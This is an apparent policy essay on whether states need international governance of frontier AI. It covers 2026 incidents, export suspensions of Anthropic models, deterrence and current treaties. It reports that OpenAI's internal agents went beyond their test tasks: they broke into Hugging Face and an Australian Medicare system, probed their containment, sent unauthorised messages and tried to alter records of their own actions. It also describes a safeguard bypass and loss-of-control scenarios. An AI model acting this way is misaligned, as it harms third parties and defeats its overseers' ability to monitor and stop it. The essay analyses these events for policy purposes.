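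The attacks in the second set were simulated, and AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity, so the percentages do not predict how often customers' agents will attack strangers. They may be a better guide to what happens inside a laboratory, since the agents in the Medicare and Hugging Face cases were also working without the usual safeguards. The newer and more capable model exceeded its task more often, but two models are too few to show that capability was the reason, and OpenAI may also have trained them differently.

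### What could the victims have done alone?

Australia could probably have prevented the Medicare intrusion. The same agent targeted two Australian institutions, and one of them protected its non-public data. The other was running an old system. After the intrusion, the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a newer, better-protected government platform, a move that was already possible before June.

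In May the government had given its agencies the right advice. It told them they did not need the most advanced AI models to stay protected and should first deal with neglected basics such as patching, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Two years earlier, national auditors had found Services Australia's procedures for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective", as IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings* reports. The agency's slow response to OpenAI's email suggests that some of this weakness remained.

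Hugging Face had a harder problem because the agents used previously unknown flaws, for which no patch existed. They also gained access through passwords and similar credentials that users had left exposed, which better habits could have prevented. Hugging Face still detected and contained the attack by itself, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents obtained some credentials and a limited amount of private data.

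Hugging Face could not find out who was responsible. It reported the intrusion to the police and announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it. OpenAI came forward five days later. Such uncertainty is an inconvenience between companies, but if an agent from an American laboratory entered a Chinese military network, or the reverse, the victim might reasonably take the intrusion for espionage or preparation for war. Better defences would make such an intrusion less likely, but if one happened, the victim would still need a prompt and believable explanation from the other side. The incident channel that the United States and China are discussing could be used to provide one.

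For the incidents of 2026, the evidence is against the strict reading of "requires", because the harm was tolerable and much of it could have been prevented domestically. International governance would make security easier, mainly through monitoring at the source and early warning, because it is easier for a few developers to watch their agents than to prepare every government website in the world for them. Notification is also the precaution that companies have least reason to take on their own. An agent that exceeds its authority costs its developer money, but telling a foreign government about it mostly benefits that government.

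### A fault in the setup or in the training?

How much these cases matter for the future depends on what caused them. One view is that they resulted from ordinary mistakes. OpenAI gave highly capable agents impossible tasks, left its safeguards off, ran the agents in a containment environment with security gaps, and missed the early signs. Each of these mistakes has a known remedy. Saxe, a security specialist, told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, but acknowledged that he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup.

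The UN's scientific panel of 40 experts partly agrees. In its press release of 21 September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel says the default interpretation of the attack on Hugging Face is neglect of basic cyber security. But it is more concerned that current training methods can give agents goals of their own and lead them to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

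The reasoning starts from a distinction in the panel's brief, quoted at length in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Making a system more capable helps when it fails for lack of knowledge or skill, but can make matters worse when it competently pursues the wrong goal, because it gets better at reaching that goal and at getting around obstacles. The panel places the July agents in the second group. If the panel is right, a developer that fixes each hole in the enclosure is preparing for its current agents, and its next ones may find holes nobody has thought of.

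OpenAI's own evidence gives the panel some support. During a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents tried to probe the surrounding systems more often and sent each other unauthorised messages more frequently. The training sometimes rewarded the probing. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment (the fit between an agent's goals and its developer's) as of security.

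Much depends on whether monitoring keeps working. OpenAI is confident that it could have caught the July agents early, largely because they stated their plans plainly in their written reasoning. A future agent whose written reasoning no longer reflected its plans would be much harder to catch this way. Nobody has shown that agents will develop like this, but the July agents did try to alter records of their own actions. The safer conclusion is that known remedies would have prevented this attack, but that nobody can yet say how long they will be enough.

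The two views also imply different problems for governments. If good housekeeping is sufficient, the precaution is a small burden compared with the damage an incident can do to the developer and its host country, so each state would take it whatever the others did. If safety requires developers to slow down or delay their best models, the burden is a large one, and each country will worry that the others will use the time to overtake it. The states then have at least an assurance problem, and perhaps an enforcement problem.

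One of the panel's findings applies whichever view is correct. No single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, according to the panel's summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Airlines and regulators face a similar problem and deal with it partly by reporting accidents and near misses to one another. The panel offers such reporting as an option, without making a recommendation.

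### A system that nobody could stop

The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The worst case would be a system that resisted every attempt to shut it down and could keep running on computers its developer did not own. The incidents of 2026 were much less severe. OpenAI found the agents late, after they had gained control of one of its research clusters, but it stopped the runs and locked away the internal model.

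Some people fear that an AI agent may escape control permanently and endanger every country, wherever it came from. They argue that training already produces agents that pursue goals nobody gave them, and that more capable agents will be better at evading limits and hiding that they have done so. They also argue that competition gives developers a reason to build more capable agents before they know how to control them. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the July attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

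There is now good evidence for the first step and some for the second, but the last remains a conjecture. 80,000 Hours has ranked this risk as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, long before there were incidents to cite, and it acknowledges that the incidents have caused no significant damage. Surviving while governments and companies all try to switch a system off would also be much harder than breaking into servers for a better test score, because the system would need computers, electricity and money for as long as the struggle lasted. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI estimates neither the probability nor the timing of a severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as a sign that these systems will stay controllable.

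If such a system were possible, the case for international governance would be much stronger than for anything seen so far. Defence at home would, by assumption, stop little of the harm, and the loss could be enormous. Because one careless developer would be enough to cause it, this is a weakest-link problem, and a state without laboratories of its own could do almost nothing about it alone. The strict reading would then probably hold for most states. It might fail for a state that hosted every dangerous developer, but no such state exists.

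Even then, nearly two hundred governments would not necessarily have to act. As long as only a few companies can train the most capable agents, the important precautions are the responsibility of those companies and the two or three governments that can regulate them. These governments would be among the first victims of a failure, so each has a strong interest in preventing one at home. The number of companies and governments involved will grow if OpenAI is right about how soon others will catch up, and faster if some of them release open-weight models.

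## How far can a state protect itself alone?

A government has many ways to protect its country without help from abroad. Several of the harms of 2026 had domestic remedies. Australia could have moved its Medicare statistics to a safer platform, and French shops could have taken their refrigerators off the internet. Treaties take years to negotiate and may bind only states that were careful already, whereas a government can buy, order or forbid something at home within weeks. People who think international governance is unnecessary can argue that resilience, regulation of developers, conditions on market access, limits on chips and models, and deterrence together reduce the risk to a tolerable level, even if no single measure is enough.

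### Resilience and early defensive use of AI

Resilience is the ability to withstand an attack or accident and recover from it. It works even when nobody knows who caused the harm or which country it came from. RAND argues that in some plausible scenarios, even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that loses the race to advanced AI pull ahead afterwards. It also argues that resilience matters more when AI incidents spread more easily. No country has yet experienced such a scenario, but the reasoning fits the two-state model, in which home defence is worth most when the imported risk is large.

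AI can also speed up defence. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the average time to fix software flaws fell by roughly 47% in 2025 as AI scanning became widespread, though other improvements may have contributed. A country whose companies get the best models first can repair its software before attackers have comparable tools.

This head start does little to protect systems that nobody can repair quickly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, point out that operators of critical infrastructure may leave flaws in place for years, because a plant cannot stop running or the software's maker has gone out of business. Resilience also does not stop threats at their source, so a country that relies on it must maintain its defences for as long as the danger lasts.

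Some supporters of stronger defence doubt that it can be purely national. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies assess threats and develop countermeasures together, because the talent, chips, cloud services and software come from many countries. This is mainly an argument that cooperation works better, since a large country could do most of the work alone, but more slowly and with fewer specialists.

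### Regulating developers at home

A government with frontier developers on its territory can regulate the most important precautions against agents that exceed their authority. It can tell a company how to confine its agents and how closely to monitor them, even during internal tests. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* contrasts such binding duties with the voluntary federal process.

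Washington has nevertheless obtained concessions from AI developers without a statute. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that OpenAI staggered its release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 because of government concerns. That month, Anthropic promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models, to tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and to set aside computing power for government research. These cases show that a host government can change what developers do, but nobody has measured how much harm the changes prevented.

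Domestic regulation is also a good argument against the need for a treaty. If the United States restrains its laboratories to protect itself, Australians benefit even without a treaty.

But a government that considers only its own losses will stop adding precautions too early, as each state did in the two-state model when the precaution cost 25. Domestic law can also leave foreigners uninformed. California's law requires incident reports to the state, but it does not require a developer to warn a foreign government whose systems an AI agent has entered.

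### Conditions on market access

A state without frontier laboratories can still set conditions for companies that want its customers. The European Union does this on a large scale through its AI Act, which applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that developer is based. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents.

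The duties took effect in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. (Among its 27 members the Act is a form of international governance, but towards an American or Chinese developer the EU acts much like a single state.)

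There is little evidence yet that these powers reduce risk, because they are so new. They should work best on companies that have many European customers but whose products Europeans would miss least if the companies left. They work poorly on a developer that earns nothing in Europe and releases open-weight models, which the Commission cannot recall once they are released.

The Act also leaves out some of the gravest dangers. It excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover an army's secret project, whether foreign or European. It also generally excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market. Developers of the most capable models must assess risks that arise from development, which may give the Commission authority over models still in development, but the Act largely does not cover a model that its maker never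 offers in Europe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran on an unreleased model of this kind.

### Limits on chips and models

A state can try to deny foreign developers the means to build or use dangerous systems. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the limits several times. Fewer chips should mean smaller training runs and fewer copies of each model in use. The large gap between Kimi K3 and the top American models in cyber tests fits this expectation, but many other things could explain it.

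Chip controls slow a rival down but don't stop it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, partly because of better algorithms. Chips that a country already owns keep working, and attackers can run published models on modest equipment. The controls also depend on other countries. The German Marshall Fund argues that no controls on frontier AI will work without the cooperation of countries such as the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and South Korea, which provide essential parts of the supply chain.

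Limits on access to models take effect faster, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers within hours. The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly this could happen and how hard it was to confine the effect to the intended people.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. On 12 June the company received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable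 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of export control powers against a particular frontier model.

The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Better identity checks at login would have solved only part of the problem. As Greenberg Traurig explains, many people use a model through another company's software, which sends requests to the model automatically. The model's developer may know which business is paying but not who is using the software.

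The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method made the model identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model tested could also produce the exploit. One of the less capable models was Kimi K2.7, which is Chinese, so an American directive could not switch it off. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government did not publish the directive. But if the company's tests are right, the directive took a useful tool away from defenders while doing very little to limit attackers.

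The government had some reason to be cautious. Officials who learn of a flaw in the safeguards of a very capable hacking model cannot know immediately how serious it is, and a short suspension does far less harm than a major attack. The pressure also led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, though it also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

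On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Fortune (2026) quotes the Commerce Secretary's letter, which allowed the model's release to "certain trusted partners". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, so most users went about 18 days without it.

After the suspension, allies had less reason to rely on American AI in their defences. The EU's cybersecurity agency had negotiated access to Mythos 5 only in early June, according to the German Marshall Fund. Within a week of the directive, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts asked Washington to reverse it. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called for more European digital autonomy and described the suspension as a step towards normalising cut-offs of foreign services. The Commerce Department can withdraw access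 again, according to Axios.

The allies still relied on American models, however. By 1 July the European Commission was seeking closer talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos and already had a specialised OpenAI cyber model. While the restrictions were in force, several European governments also joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains. An executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments would work with American suppliers where possible and build without them otherwise. Cohere would profit from that approach, but it is sensible when American models may become unavailable overnight.

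If many countries respond by building their own frontier models, the directive will have made the original problem harder, because there will be more laboratories from which a dangerous agent could escape and more governments whose regulation matters to everyone else.

### Is a technological lead the best defence?

Donald Trump told Axios that the United States was leading everybody in AI "by a lot". His administration treats keeping that lead as a matter of national security, and the case for doing so is stronger than critics sometimes admit. The country with the best models learns first what they can do and has time to prepare before others catch up. It can regulate the most dangerous models directly because its own companies make them. No rival can use superior AI to coerce it. On this view, accepting a rule that slows American developers means giving up all three advantages in return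 for promises that China might not keep.

Abiri (2025) says in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the version of this argument that would sacrifice safety rules for speed depends on three false assumptions: that a lead lasts, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that a faster country is a safer one.

On the first, Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Those figures are now old, and Kimi K3's cyber results suggest that a substantial American lead can persist. But he is still partly right, because a country can stay ahead for years while open-weight models keep gaining each dangerous ability soon after it first appears.

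Abiri's second reply is less convincing. He argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, but much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation. OpenAI described its pause in training during the summer of 2026 as costly, so at least some precautions slow a developer down. Testing a finished model for a few weeks is much cheaper than stopping a training run, and an argument about regulation in general doesn't account for that difference.

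The third assumption matters most. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already leads developers to neglect safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as AI becomes more capable. Sarah Kreps instead thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how advanced their rivals are, so a faster and more open race might prevent miscalculation. But a race gives each side reasons to hide its progress, which would remove the openness her argument depends on. OpenAI's lapses before the attack on Hugging Face are consistent with Brundage's warning, but competition may not have caused them.

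If two countries each relax their rules because they expect the other to do so, both may suffer accidents and misuse that the rules would have prevented, perhaps without either gaining a lead. If each mainly fears falling behind, credible assurance that the other will hold back could solve the problem, but if each would still try to win, an agreement would also need enforcement.

A country can also combine a lead in AI with domestic controls, as the Trump administration's conduct shows. It came to office determined to deregulate AI and then, in Axios' description, created an ad hoc licensing regime for the most capable models. Relying on a lead has a further limit that no policy can remove, because a lead can protect only the leading country and those with which it chooses to share.

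### Deterrence by sabotage

A large lead may also frighten the countries behind. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) doubts that powerful AI would easily let one state impose its will on the rest, because that state would still have to survive retaliation. But it warns that foreign governments might still be extremely worried.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act on such fears. They argue that no great power would let another gain sole control of superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If a state tried, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin by spying on the project and covertly damaging it, then move to open cyber attacks, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. If every capable state expects this, none has much reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement "mutual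 assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

States have sabotaged programmes they feared. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyber attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases suggest that a threat of sabotage could be credible, but they are poor evidence that it would deter a government, since Iran went on enriching uranium and North Korea built nuclear weapons.

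The nuclear comparison also breaks down in an important way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) works out how much a state would have to gain before a nuclear first strike became worthwhile. If π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the fixed cost of acting, the required gain is

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose that D is 1,000 and I is 10. If the strike has an even chance of working, the gain must exceed 1,020. If it has one chance in ten, the gain must exceed 9,100. A state that can reliably strike back therefore gives others very little reason to attack it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people at most intellectual work. If the first country to build it would dominate all the others, none of them could strike back. If that country lost control of the system, its rivals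 would suffer too. Waiting does not keep a state safe in either case.

That argument assumes that AGI would bring complete dominance. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI would not let a state escape nuclear retaliation. MAIM is also meant to preserve deterrence, by threatening to sabotage a state's AI projects before it gains dominance instead of punishing it afterwards. This threat works only if each side can see the other's progress in time to act.

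AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that a state could track its rivals' AI progress well enough to protect itself alone. Satellites and trade records may reveal data centres and chips but not a better algorithm, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised officials who were watching China closely. A breakthrough might come too quickly for anyone to respond, or in one of many scattered laboratories. Spies monitoring a rival's progress may also steal its discoveries, so monitoring could look like an attempt to win the race. Missing a breakthrough could leave a state permanently behind, and mistaking an ordinary computing project for a bid for dominance could start a war.

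Better security against model theft might make matters worse by weakening the milder forms of deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if laboratories became very hard to hack or infiltrate, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers MAIM's critics by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. The defence is reasonable, but the measures would need a good deal of cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to communicate about escalation, keep data centres away from cities and, eventually, use AI to help with inspections. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that each state would have to limit its own AI development as well as threaten its rivals'. A scheme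 with shared expectations and inspections is close to international governance.

Deterrence can also take less dangerous forms. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making a country's AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends announcing in advance that theft of a model or an attack on AI infrastructure would bring sanctions or diplomatic penalties. Such threats are suited to deterring hostile governments, which have something to lose, but they do little to prevent accidents or deter criminals nobody can identify. Fearon thinks AI's main threat to security is that it could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups, which are also hard to deter.

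### Which states have which tools?

The United States and Australia could both announce that they will protect themselves, but they would be starting from very different positions.

| Tool | United States, host of frontier laboratories | Australia, host of none |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Can build it, with early access to the best models | Can build it, but relies on foreign companies for the best models |
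| Regulation of developers | Reaches security, internal tests and release | Reaches what foreign companies do in its market, but hardly their laboratories |
| Market access | A large market that most developers want | A small market that a developer could leave |
| Limits on chips and models | Can impose both, with allies' help on chips | Has few of its own and may lose access through another state's decision |
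| Deterrence | Can threaten sanctions, cyber attacks or force | Can protest and prosecute, and relies on allies for larger threats |

Other states fall between these two. The EU has a market that few companies want to lose, the Netherlands makes machines that chip factories cannot do without, and Britain has testing expertise that developers value. A government can therefore influence frontier AI without hosting a leading laboratory. But each asset is narrow, and threatening to withhold it may lead the other side to withhold something in return.

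The United States' national tools may well be enough against most incidents like those of 2026. They are weaker against a contagious disease that starts abroad or a dangerous agent from a Chinese laboratory, because American regulators control neither source. Australia can do much to reduce ordinary cyber damage, but it must rely on other governments for almost every precaution inside a frontier laboratory. It could accept whatever precautions they choose or try to influence them.

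Deeks (2023), a former legal adviser on the US National Security Council staff, predicted in *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* that states would mostly act alone or in small groups. She compared AI with hostile cyber operations, where governments have struggled to agree on global rules, and rejected the analogy with nuclear arms control. She expected like-minded states to develop common standards while using espionage, covert action, sanctions and criminal prosecution against rivals. She thought a wider agreement would be very difficult without an international crisis.

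Deeks wrote about AI that governments use for national security decisions and have strong reasons to keep secret. Commercial models are easier to observe and regulate, so her pessimism may not fully apply to them. Still, American access controls and Pax Silica look much more like her forecast than like a nuclear-style regime.

But she was predicting what states will do, and they may do too little. Her argument also counts more against a universal treaty than against international governance in general, which can include an agreement between two allies. Australia could ask the United States to promise prompt warning when an American AI agent enters Australian systems, or notice before the next suspension of a model that Australia's defenders use.

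## Which arrangements count as international governance, and which exist?

An arrangement counts as international governance if two or more states are party to it, it creates expectations of each state, and each can learn whether the others meet them. For example, if the United States and Australia agreed to warn each other whenever an AI agent from one country entered systems in the other, that would count.

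The third part of the test requires less than verification. If every government sent the others a yearly report on how it supervised its laboratories, that would be a way to learn, even though a dishonest government could leave out the worst cases. The first part is also easy to meet. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) uses the classic definition of multilateralism, in which three or more states coordinate their relations under general principles. A deal between two allies doesn't meet that definition, but it can still pass the test. A government that rejects "global governance" may therefore be rejecting only some of the arrangements that could help it.

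These arrangements can ask for very little or a great deal. Roughly from weakest to strongest, and with the Medicare intrusion as an example, states can agree to:

1. **Exchange information.** The United States might have shared research on how agents escape from tests, if it chose to.
2. **Notify each other of incidents.** Australia would have heard about the intrusion by a deadline, once OpenAI knew of it.
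3. **Follow common standards.** Both countries would expect developers to confine and monitor their agents in the same way.
4. **Recognise each other's checks.** Australia would accept an American evaluation of a model, which saves work but makes Australia depend on the quality of American evaluators.
5. **Accept binding duties.** The United States would owe Australia, under a treaty, a law that made developers monitor their agents.
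6. **Allow inspection.** Foreign or international experts could visit a laboratory and check that its monitoring was running.
7. **Create an international agency.** A permanent staff would set standards for all the members, inspect them, or both.

The order is only approximate. A binding duty to report intrusions within three days might do more for security than a voluntary standard covering everything a laboratory does. An agency that can only hold conferences is weaker than an inspection agreement between two states.

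### How the existing arrangements do on the test

| Arrangement | Date | Parties | What it expects | How others can learn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Opened for signature September 2024 | European and other states, and the EU | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Reports to a conference of the parties | Passes, but with an exception for national security |
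| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | November 2024 | At its launch, institutes and offices of nine countries and the EU | Joint research and testing, where members see fit | Joint tests and shared results | Borderline, because members have no firm duties |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Panel's term began February 2026; Dialogue met July 2026, next session May 2027 | Open to all UN members | Nothing beyond taking part | Yearly report on the technology, but none on what states do | Fails the second part |
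| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | At first 21 countries and the European Commission | Common standards, shared incident reports, study of a new institution | None yet | Fails the third part |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | One state and six companies | Internal controls and outside audits | Auditors, for the companies | Fails the first part |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November 2026 | Six states, ten companies and four civil society groups | Common evaluations, incident alerts, clearer liability | A public repository of test results, still to be built | Would pass if the parties build what they promised |

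The only binding treaty in the table is the Council of Europe's convention, which was written mainly to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not national security. The Council is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign the convention, but signatories are bound only once they ratify it. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence at all.

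These exceptions cover what governments do for their own security, so a commercial chatbot is not exempt just because terrorists might misuse it. But the convention does not require states to screen DNA orders or to warn one another about intrusions. Like the EU's AI Act, it also generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use.

The national AI institutes work directly on security, but their obligations to each other are much weaker. According to the mission statement in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, which uses the network's former name, members plan to study the risks of advanced AI, build common practices for testing it, and share results "as appropriate", so an institute could share nothing without breaking a promise. An earlier statement of intent, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, also listed monitoring AI harms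 and incidents as something the signatories might do.

Such cooperation is still useful because institutes can learn about models from countries outside the network. For example, Britain and the United States jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3. The American government took part while rejecting global governance, which suggests that it does not object to the lower steps.

The UN's bodies have the widest membership and require the least of their members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and asked the UN to return to its core missions, listing international peace and security first.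 By that reasoning, the United States should find a UN role limited to weapons and cross-border attacks easier to accept than one covering all of AI, but Kratsios's speech to the Security Council gave little sign that it does.

The first Global Dialogue, in Geneva, attracted more than 4,000 participants from 170 countries and over 1,500 written submissions, according to *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026). Neither the Dialogue nor the panel imposes obligations on states, but they could make an agreement easier to reach if they lead states to accept the same account of a danger.

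Technical standards may come sooner. Biometric Update reports that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, set up a group in July 2026 on how to identify and trust AI agents, and that 54 governments backed it. The ITU's security group has also increased its projects on agents from 8 to 25 in a year, covering auditable records and ways to suspend an agent. If agents had carried a reliable identity, Hugging Face might have learned who was attacking it without waiting for OpenAI to come forward. But an agent that breaks out of a test might not carry its identity. Also, only governments can make developers use the standards.

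### Two declarations and an accord

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the UN in September. The statement warns of serious risks to safety and security if states manage frontier AI badly. The signatories want developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses agreed levels of capability (quoted in Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear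 sites (News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and South Africa were among the first signatories. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those missing. Later supporters brought the total to more than 30 countries. But *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the statement does not bind anyone, establish an agency or define the levels of capability that would bring states together. The statement is better understood as a request for governance, and most of the governments that could grant it have not signed.

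The Paris Call of November comes closer to meeting the test. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of their promises. Governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for evaluating advanced models, drawing on the network of institutes. The evaluations will focus particularly on cyber attacks, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control, so they cover all three threats. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They will also strengthen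 early warning and notification of serious incidents.

Some duties apply only to developers or only to governments. Developers promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to have a way of shutting the models down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and to give whistle-blowers a safe way to report dangers. The liability promise addresses a gap that the Medicare intrusion exposed.

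The Paris communiqué has no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, given the industry's record with voluntary standards. The text can still make later checking possible, because once companies publish comparable results, outsiders can see which companies have published nothing. The repository would reveal less about governments, so other states would need a different source to find out whether Bahrain or France had protected its whistle-blowers.

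The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes. The US Treasury Secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting. (Global News counts Japan as an endorser, but it is not on the Canadian government's list of signatories.) The lack of a US government signature matters a little less than it seems, because OpenAI and Anthropic signed for themselves and can invite foreign evaluators without waiting for the US government. But a company can change its mind, and its government can suddenly overrule it, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed.

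Donald Trump preferred a domestic agreement. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and The Brussels Times describes it as mainly self-regulation.

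The accord fails the test because the United States is the only government that is party to it. Its lack of legal force is a separate weakness, since even an American statute with heavy fines would fail the test and a voluntary agreement between two governments could pass. Under the accord, no foreign government has a right to see what the auditors find or to complain if a company ignores them. Even so, it might protect Australians better than the September statement that their prime minister signed, because it covers the company whose agent entered the Medicare website. If the United States promised to pass the auditors' findings to its allies, and they promised something similar in return, the accord and these promises together would be international governance.

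### Proposals for a framework

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants governments to fill the gap quickly. In September he asked the General Assembly to work towards a multilateral AI risk management framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At an AI safety summit in Barbados in November, he urged UN members to establish such a framework by the following year, The Brussels Times reports. Independent oversight would meet the third part of the test, but its effectiveness would depend largely on whether the overseers could inspect laboratories or only read what governments sent them.

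The General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December to build political support before the next Global Dialogue. Such a meeting can show how many states want a framework, but they would still have to negotiate and adopt one.

In September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention is a treaty that usually sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements, as the climate convention of 1992 did. Biometric Update reports that he looked to the ITU for technical standards and the IAEA for verification, but wanted to begin with comparable tests and cross-border reporting of incidents. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration in support. This is a modest start, at the second and third steps, but those steps would have helped Australia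 most in June.

AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights organisation, considers the whole effort a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argued that the EU and the United States could act immediately by enforcing existing European rules and laws against hacking, and by threatening executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions.

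Spielkamp is right that those two governments could do a great deal without a treaty, and probably sooner than with one. But governments can enforce their laws while they negotiate a treaty, and he is relying on these two to protect everyone else. If Washington decides not to prosecute, his approach gives Australians no more influence over that decision than they have now.

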